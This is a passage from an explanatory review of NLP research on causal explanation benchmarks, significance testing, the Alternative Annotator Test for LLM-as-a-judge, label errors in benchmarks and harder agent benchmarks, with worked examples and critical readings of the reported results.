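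In one dataset about nurses, age and years in nursing each have three levels, numbered 0 to 2, and the level for years is 0.8 × the age level + noise, rounded. A nurse aged 34–44 (level 1) with noise of 0.1 gets 0.9, which rounds to level 1, or 10–19 years. If the age changes to 46–55 (level 2) and the noise stays the same, the result is 1.7, which rounds to level 2, or 20–25 years. The counterfactual nurse is therefore both older and more experienced, whereas someone asked to edit only the age might well have left the experience unchanged.

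LIBERTy has three datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | What the explained model predicts | Counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interviews with nurses | No violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Posts on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statements | Weak, qualified or outstanding | 998 |

Toker and colleagues scored explanations in two ways. *Error distance* is how far the estimated effect is from the true one, and 0 is perfect. Their *order-faithfulness* score turns the 2023 standard into a number: how often the explanation puts two changes in the right order, where 1 is perfect and guessing would get about 0.5. These are averages over five explained models:

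| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, encoder without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by an LLM | 0.55 | 0.49 |
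| Erasing the concept inside the model (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

On LIBERTy, LLM-written counterfactuals rank effects no better than guessing, although they were the clear winners on CEBaB. The team argues that people and LLMs both edit as little as possible, so CEBaB rewarded LLMs for imitating human editors. This seems right but incomplete, because LIBERTy may also favor matching. The matched texts come from GPT-4o and the same equations as the true counterfactuals, while the LLM-written counterfactuals came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to guess how one concept would affect the others. The team also describes its prompt as the best of four, but a simpler one had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57), a difference too small to change the ranking.

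The winning method's lead also needs a caveat, because its encoder and one of the five explained models are both DeBERTa models trained to predict the outcome. The method's error is 0.16 when explaining that model but 0.48 when explaining GPT-4o, only slightly lower than the runner-up's 0.52.

The same pairs show how strongly each model reacts to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that some LLMs, including GPT-4o, react little to demographic details, probably because developers trained them not to. The CV results mostly fit this, but in the nurse interviews, changing a nurse's race moved GPT-4o's predictions by 0.72, more than it moved any other model's and more than the 0.48 built into the equations.

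Because every LIBERTy text is synthetic, the benchmark cannot show whether the methods would rank the same way on human writing. People may convey age or race differently from GPT-4o, and a method could do well on one kind of text and badly on the other. Thirteen annotators rated the texts as fluent and the counterfactuals as believable (4.44 out of 5). They could find or infer 94% of the intended concept values, but only 85% in the CV data, so some changes may hardly show in the text. The equations need not match the real world, since the benchmark tests explanations of a model rather than of society.

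### Preferences, and a map of the model's reasoning

Explanations of this kind can also address why a person or an LLM prefers one answer to another, which is the subject of *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (2025) by Calderon, Liat Ein-Dor of IBM Research and Reichart. According to Toker and colleagues, the paper covers human preferences, LLMs used as judges, and reward models, which score answers during an LLM's training.

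In CausaLM, CEBaB and LIBERTy, the researchers choose the concepts and lay down the causal graph in advance. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, try to discover both. Their graph describes how an LLM gets from a text to an answer, and the graph is itself the explanation. They build it in four steps:

1. The LLM classifies a set of texts, for example by disease.
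2. It proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, and marks which classes each concept supports in each text. It might mark a headache as evidence for both migraine and sinusitis.
3. It rewrites the texts in long chains, changing one concept at a time. The program keeps a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did.
4. A causal discovery algorithm works out from all these texts which concepts influence each other and the answer.

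The team applied this to three LLMs. On LIBERTy's disease texts, all three produced concepts that matched the symptoms in the original equations, but connected them differently. On movie reviews, the concepts differed too.

The true graph is unknown, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested whether the concepts that point directly to the answer predict it well. These concepts predicted the answer with 63–84% accuracy, 2 to 8 points better than the average of other sets of concepts. This is modest support for the graph, and a concept can also predict an answer without causing it, which is the problem that CausaLM addresses. The LLM also names the concepts, labels the texts, rewrites them and checks the rewrites, so its mistakes in one step can carry over to the next. The team acknowledges this and suggests human audits.

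### Who are the explanations for?

The group deliberately favors concepts that people can name. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, argue that researchers should design explanations around the people who will use them. A physician needs to know why the model reached its conclusion about one patient, while a scientist wants patterns across a dataset. A regulator may only need to check that a model works equally well for two groups. Scores for every word of a long document would overwhelm most users.

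To find out which explanation methods people use, Calderon and Reichart retrieved more than 14,000 papers from the search engine Semantic Scholar and had an LLM pick out the roughly 2,000 relevant ones. The LLM also labeled the type of explanation in each paper, and agreed with human experts over 90% of the time. Explanations of internal components, such as individual neurons, were rare outside NLP. Nearly half of the papers from other fields had a model explain its own answer in ordinary language. SHAP and LIME, two older methods for scoring the parts of an input, were also popular, which Calderon and Reichart attributed to convenient software.

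If SHAP is popular because it is convenient, other fields may not analyze neurons because doing so is inconvenient, which makes use weaker evidence of need. Popularity is also a poor guide to quality, since a model's explanation of its own answer can be fluent but unfaithful to how it produced that answer. And the paper argues on behalf of physicians, regulators and customers, while a survey of papers covers only researchers who publish.

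Work that Calderon and Reichart cite helps make a good case for studying a model's internal components. Damai Dai and colleagues (2022) located neurons tied to particular facts and altered them to change what the model produced. Counterfactual texts can show that a model has a fact wrong, but not where in the model to repair it. Studying internal components can also be causal, as in the work by Jesse Vig and colleagues (2020) to find which parts of a model contribute to gender bias.

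The bigger advantage of such research is that it can start without a list of concepts. A counterfactual test covers only the concepts that someone thought to name, so it may miss a model's most worrying behavior. Calderon and Reichart accept that developers need to understand internal components, but they object to treating developers as the only audience.

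## How does the group decide whether an evaluation can be trusted?

Suppose two programs sort the same 100 reviews into positive and negative. Program A gets 82 right and program B gets 78. They are both right or both wrong on 90 of the reviews, so the gap comes from the other ten, where A is right seven times and B three times. If the programs were equally good, each of those ten reviews would be a coin toss, and A would be right on seven or more of them about 17% of the time. With 1,000 reviews in the same proportions, the programs would disagree on 100, and equally good programs would give A 70 or more of those about 0.004% of the time. A four-point lead is therefore weak evidence that A is better with 100 reviews, but very strong evidence with 1,000.

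Both percentages are p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis (here, that A is no better than B) is true. Researchers set a threshold in advance, usually 5%, and call a result statistically significant if its p-value is lower, though a significant gap can still be too small to matter.

### Choosing a significance test

The coin-toss calculation is a sign test, which counts wins and ignores their size. Many other tests exist, and Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, proposed a procedure for choosing one:

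1. If the gap between the systems follows a known distribution, use a test built on that distribution, such as the paired t-test. This often suits accuracy, because averages over many examples tend toward a bell curve.
2. If the distribution is unknown and the data are small enough, use a permutation or bootstrap test. In a permutation test, a computer swaps the two systems' results at random on each example, recalculates the gap, and counts how often it is at least as large as the real one. In a bootstrap test, it draws new test sets from the old one, with repeats.
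3. If the data are too large for that, use a test that needs only wins or ranks, such as the sign test.

"Small enough" in step 2 refers to computing time. According to the guide, the bootstrap works poorly on small test sets, so anyone who follows the diagram alone could use it on a test set that is too small. In *Appendix*, Dror and Reichart (2018) recommended specific tests for the field's common tasks and measures.

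Dror and colleagues also checked how researchers were using significance tests. Of the 180 experimental long papers at ACL 2017, a leading NLP conference, only 63 reported a significance test. Of those, 21 did not name the test, and six of the other 42 used an unsuitable one. The journal TACL, which Reichart later co-edited, did better. Of its 33 experimental papers, 18 reported a significance test, and all those that named the test used a suitable one.

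The standard statistical tests assume that the examples are independent, but many NLP test sets contain sentences from the same article or author. These sentences may provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones, and nobody yet knew how to measure the difference.

### Several datasets, several training runs

A researcher who tests whether one system beats another on 20 independent datasets, using a 5% significance threshold, has a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if the systems are equally good. Only three of the 110 ACL 2017 papers that used several datasets corrected for this.

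In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017), Dror, Baumer, Marina Bogomolov and Reichart had proposed a remedy that estimates on how many datasets A is really better. When the datasets may depend on one another, the researcher sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the u-th by N − u + 1, and stops when a product exceeds 0.05. Five datasets might give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.2. Four are below 0.05, but the first four products are 0.005, 0.016, 0.036 and 0.06, so the researcher can claim that A is better on only three datasets. The chance of claiming too many is at most 5%.

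Neural networks add another source of chance because they start from random values. The same model can score 79 after one training run and 82 after the next. In *Deep Dominance* (2019), Dror, Segev Shlomov and Reichart compared whole sets of runs. Suppose A's sorted scores are 78, 81, 82, 83 and 84, and B's are 79, 80, 80, 81 and 82. A leads at every rank except the lowest, with gaps of −1, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The squared gaps add up to 14, and B's only lead contributes 1 of that, or 7%. If B's share were zero, A would be better at every rank. The method accepts A as better if B's share is below 50% even after adding a margin for the limited number of runs. It requires training both models repeatedly, which few groups can afford for a large LLM. Dror, Shlomov, Reichart and Lotem Peled-Cohen also wrote a 2020 book, *Statistical Significance Testing for Natural Language Processing*.

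### Can an LLM replace human annotators?

Researchers increasingly use LLMs to label texts or grade answers in place of people, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. They often check the LLM by measuring its agreement with the majority label of several annotators. But individual annotators do not always match the majority either, so it is hard to tell whether 60% agreement is good enough. SimLex-999 had a similar problem with its human ceiling.

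Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the LLM with each person on equal terms:

1. At least three people and the LLM label a sample of texts, usually 50 to 100.
2. Leave out one person. For each text, find the share of the remaining people who chose the LLM's label and the share who chose the left-out person's label. The one with the larger share is closer to the group. (For numerical ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings.)
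3. Let ρ(LLM) be the share of texts on which the LLM is at least as close as the person, and ρ(person) the share on which the person is at least as close as the LLM. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's figure, because people cost more. The LLM wins if ρ(LLM) is significantly higher than ρ(person) − ε in a paired t-test.
5. Do the same for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The *winning rate* is the share of people the LLM wins against, and it passes at 0.5 or more.

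The recommended ε is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.

In an invented example, three trained annotators label 100 reviews as positive, neutral or negative. On one review, Ana chose "neutral" while Ben, Chloe and the LLM chose "positive". With Ana left out, the LLM matches both remaining people and she matches neither, so the LLM is closer. The full count might be:

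| Left out | LLM closer | Person closer | Tie | ρ(LLM) | ρ(person) − 0.15 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 8 | 80 | 0.92 | 0.73 | under 0.001 |
| Ben | 8 | 12 | 80 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.008 |
| Chloe | 3 | 17 | 80 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The LLM wins against Ana and Ben, even after the correction, but its lead of 0.01 over Chloe's reduced figure could easily be chance. Its winning rate is 2/3, so it passes. To rank several LLMs, Calderon and colleagues suggest using the average of ρ(LLM), which is 0.88 here.

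The result in this example depends on the allowance, ε. With ε at zero, the LLM would not beat any annotator, since even its lead over Ana (0.92 to 0.88) could be chance. Calderon and colleagues found a similar effect in real data when they varied ε for four LLMs. Below 0.05, the LLMs failed on every dataset but one, while above 0.3 they passed on almost every dataset. A pass therefore means that the LLM is not much worse than a typical annotator, given its price. The recommended values also give the LLM the most leeway against experts, whose labels are the most reliable. Calderon and colleagues justify this by the cost of experts. They accept any value that a researcher can defend, so it is important to choose the value before seeing the results.

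They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B v0.3. Newer models have since replaced all six. The table shows the results for prompts without worked examples. Two tasks involve images, which only the first four models could process.

| Task | Annotators | LLMs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
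| Aspects of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 trained | 5 of 6 |
| Relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 trained | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions (images) | 6 trained | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of tangram shapes (images) | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |
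| Better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |

Of the 56 pairings, 25 passed. Calderon and colleagues write that almost all the models passed on skin lesions, but their figures show that two of the four did. Four worked examples in the prompt were enough for two models to pass on summaries.

An LLM can pass the test without judging well if most items have the same label. Experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score for factual consistency, so an LLM that always answered "5" would tie with them most of the time and pass. Mistral, the only model that gave top scores about as often as the experts, passed on factual consistency, although its ratings of summaries overall barely correlated with theirs. Calderon and colleagues offer a weighted version of the test that gives rare labels more influence.

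### Later uses and a second version

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of the internal components of LLMs, reports a typical use. For each of two tasks, it compares an LLM judge with three graduate students on 50 items. The judges reached winning rates of 2/3 and 3/3.

The test is easier to pass when researchers try many judges. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated grading in economics and medicine, at least one combination of LLM and prompt passed on 90 of 103 grading criteria (87%), but only 42% of the 5,787 attempts passed. With about 56 attempts per criterion, a pass by chance is more likely, as it is with many datasets, so 87% is best read as an upper limit. It would be safer to choose the combination using some answers and test it on others.

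It is also hard to compare an LLM with individual annotators when each person labels very little. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators rate ten pairs each, which was too little data to test the LLM against any one of them. The paper therefore treats the winning rate as uninformative and reports the average ρ(LLM) instead.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which Reichart and Calderon co-wrote, removed the need to track individual annotators. The first version required each person to label about 30 items, but the 2025 experiments included people who labeled different subsets. *AltRA-Test* overstates this requirement when it says the same people had to label every item.

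The new test measures agreement within a panel, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the LLM's label. The LLM passes if this replacement almost never increases the panel's disagreement by more than 10%. For example, if people agree at 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's agreement must almost always be at least 0.56.

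*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from outside the group, offers a rival test of whether an LLM can join a panel without noticeably raising or lowering agreement among its members. The LLM blended in when rating films, but the study could not show that it did when judging political claims. The test suits studies of how people differ, but it has a drawback for someone who only wants good labels, because an LLM can fail by making the panel more consistent.

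These tests are still needed for newer models. Omar and colleagues ran 18 LLMs, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 35% of the model-dataset pairs passed, and with the best prompt for each pair, 47% did. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. No model passed on four of the datasets with the standard prompt. On one of these, about loneliness, agreement among people was 0.90, and replacing one of them with an LLM lowered it to 0.61 at best.

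An LLM can also pass overall but fail for one group of people. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed when compared with the whole pool of annotators. When Omar and colleagues tested 13 demographic groups separately, three of the four failed when compared with Latinx annotators.

### When the people are wrong

All of these tests reward agreement with people, even where people make mistakes. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. An LLM therefore scores lower when it is right and the majority is wrong than if it had agreed with the majority.

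They reply that true labels are usually unavailable and that the accepted substitute is the collective answer of several people. They recommend using experts where possible. If researchers trust only one expert, they can measure how close the LLM and some non-experts come to that expert's labels. If true answers exist, as in an exam, researchers can use those and set ε to zero. This advice is reasonable but does not help when experts share a mistake and no answer key exists. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their version cannot detect errors that the LLM shares with the annotators.

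They could check the new test against known answers on one dataset, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. Eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But people labeled 94% of these photographs correctly, so the check provides little evidence about how the test performs on tasks where people often make mistakes.

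Human labels may often be wrong, even in well-known benchmarks. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), which Reichart co-wrote, used LLMs to look for such errors. The team took 160 examples from each of four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with its source. Four LLMs (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 3 and Mistral) labeled every example with four prompts, and the team averaged their probabilities. Where the result contradicted the original label, two of the authors rechecked the example without seeing either label.

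| Dataset | Labels the LLMs disputed | Labels that proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

In one case, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the original label for "She is the nominee in 2016" was "inconsistent." Across the four datasets, the original label was wrong in 84 of 182 disputes (46%), so the LLMs were mistaken slightly more often than the people. When the LLMs were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

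Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83% and GPT-4o's from 74% to 83%. Llama 3 gained only three points. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on examples from the same datasets, fell from 76% to 73% and dropped from second to eighth place on the paper's ranking measure. This may be because it learned the datasets' labeling errors during training.

The method favors the LLMs because the authors rechecked only the labels that the LLMs disputed. With two possible labels, every correction had to match the LLMs' joint answer, so the corrections could only raise that answer's measured accuracy (from 72% to 85%, by these figures). Errors that the LLMs shared with the original annotators stayed in the data. The study is good evidence that the benchmarks contained many wrong labels, but weaker evidence of the LLMs' accuracy.

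Nahum and colleagues also hired crowd workers with minimal qualifications, whose agreement was barely above chance (0.07). An LLM that matched them would have shown very little. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only when agreement between people is at least 0.2.

### Harder tasks for agents

A benchmark can be too easy or too narrow even if its answers are correct. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026, with Reichart as last author) examines this problem in tests of agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks with tools such as a flight search or a refund function. In one such test, τ²-Bench, an agent handles airline, retail and telecom requests from a simulated customer. The agent succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state.

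People usually write such a task by inventing a story and then working out which tools it requires. Keren and colleagues argue that this covers only a few of the possible combinations of tools, so they reversed the order. Their program first generates sequences of tools. An LLM marks each sequence as plausible or implausible, and the program learns to favor a tool as the next step if it often follows the preceding ones in plausible sequences and rarely does in implausible ones. For instance, it can learn not to place a step that modifies a booking after one that cancels it.

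The program picks 50 or 114 sequences that differ in structure from the 2,000 in each domain, and an LLM writes a customer request and database records for each one picked. To check that a task is solvable, another agent attempts it with the correct steps as hints, but in shuffled order and with details missing. Finally, the program makes the customer vaguer and less cooperative and adds decoys, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

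Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.82–0.94 on the original tasks and 0.28–0.61 on the new ones, which contain more than twice as many distinct tool combinations. Keren and colleagues conclude that high scores on existing benchmarks often reflect saturation rather than robust ability. The drop alone does not establish that, because the new tasks have both unfamiliar tool sequences and customers the program made deliberately difficult. An agent could handle the new sequences well and still fail because the customer withheld a booking number.
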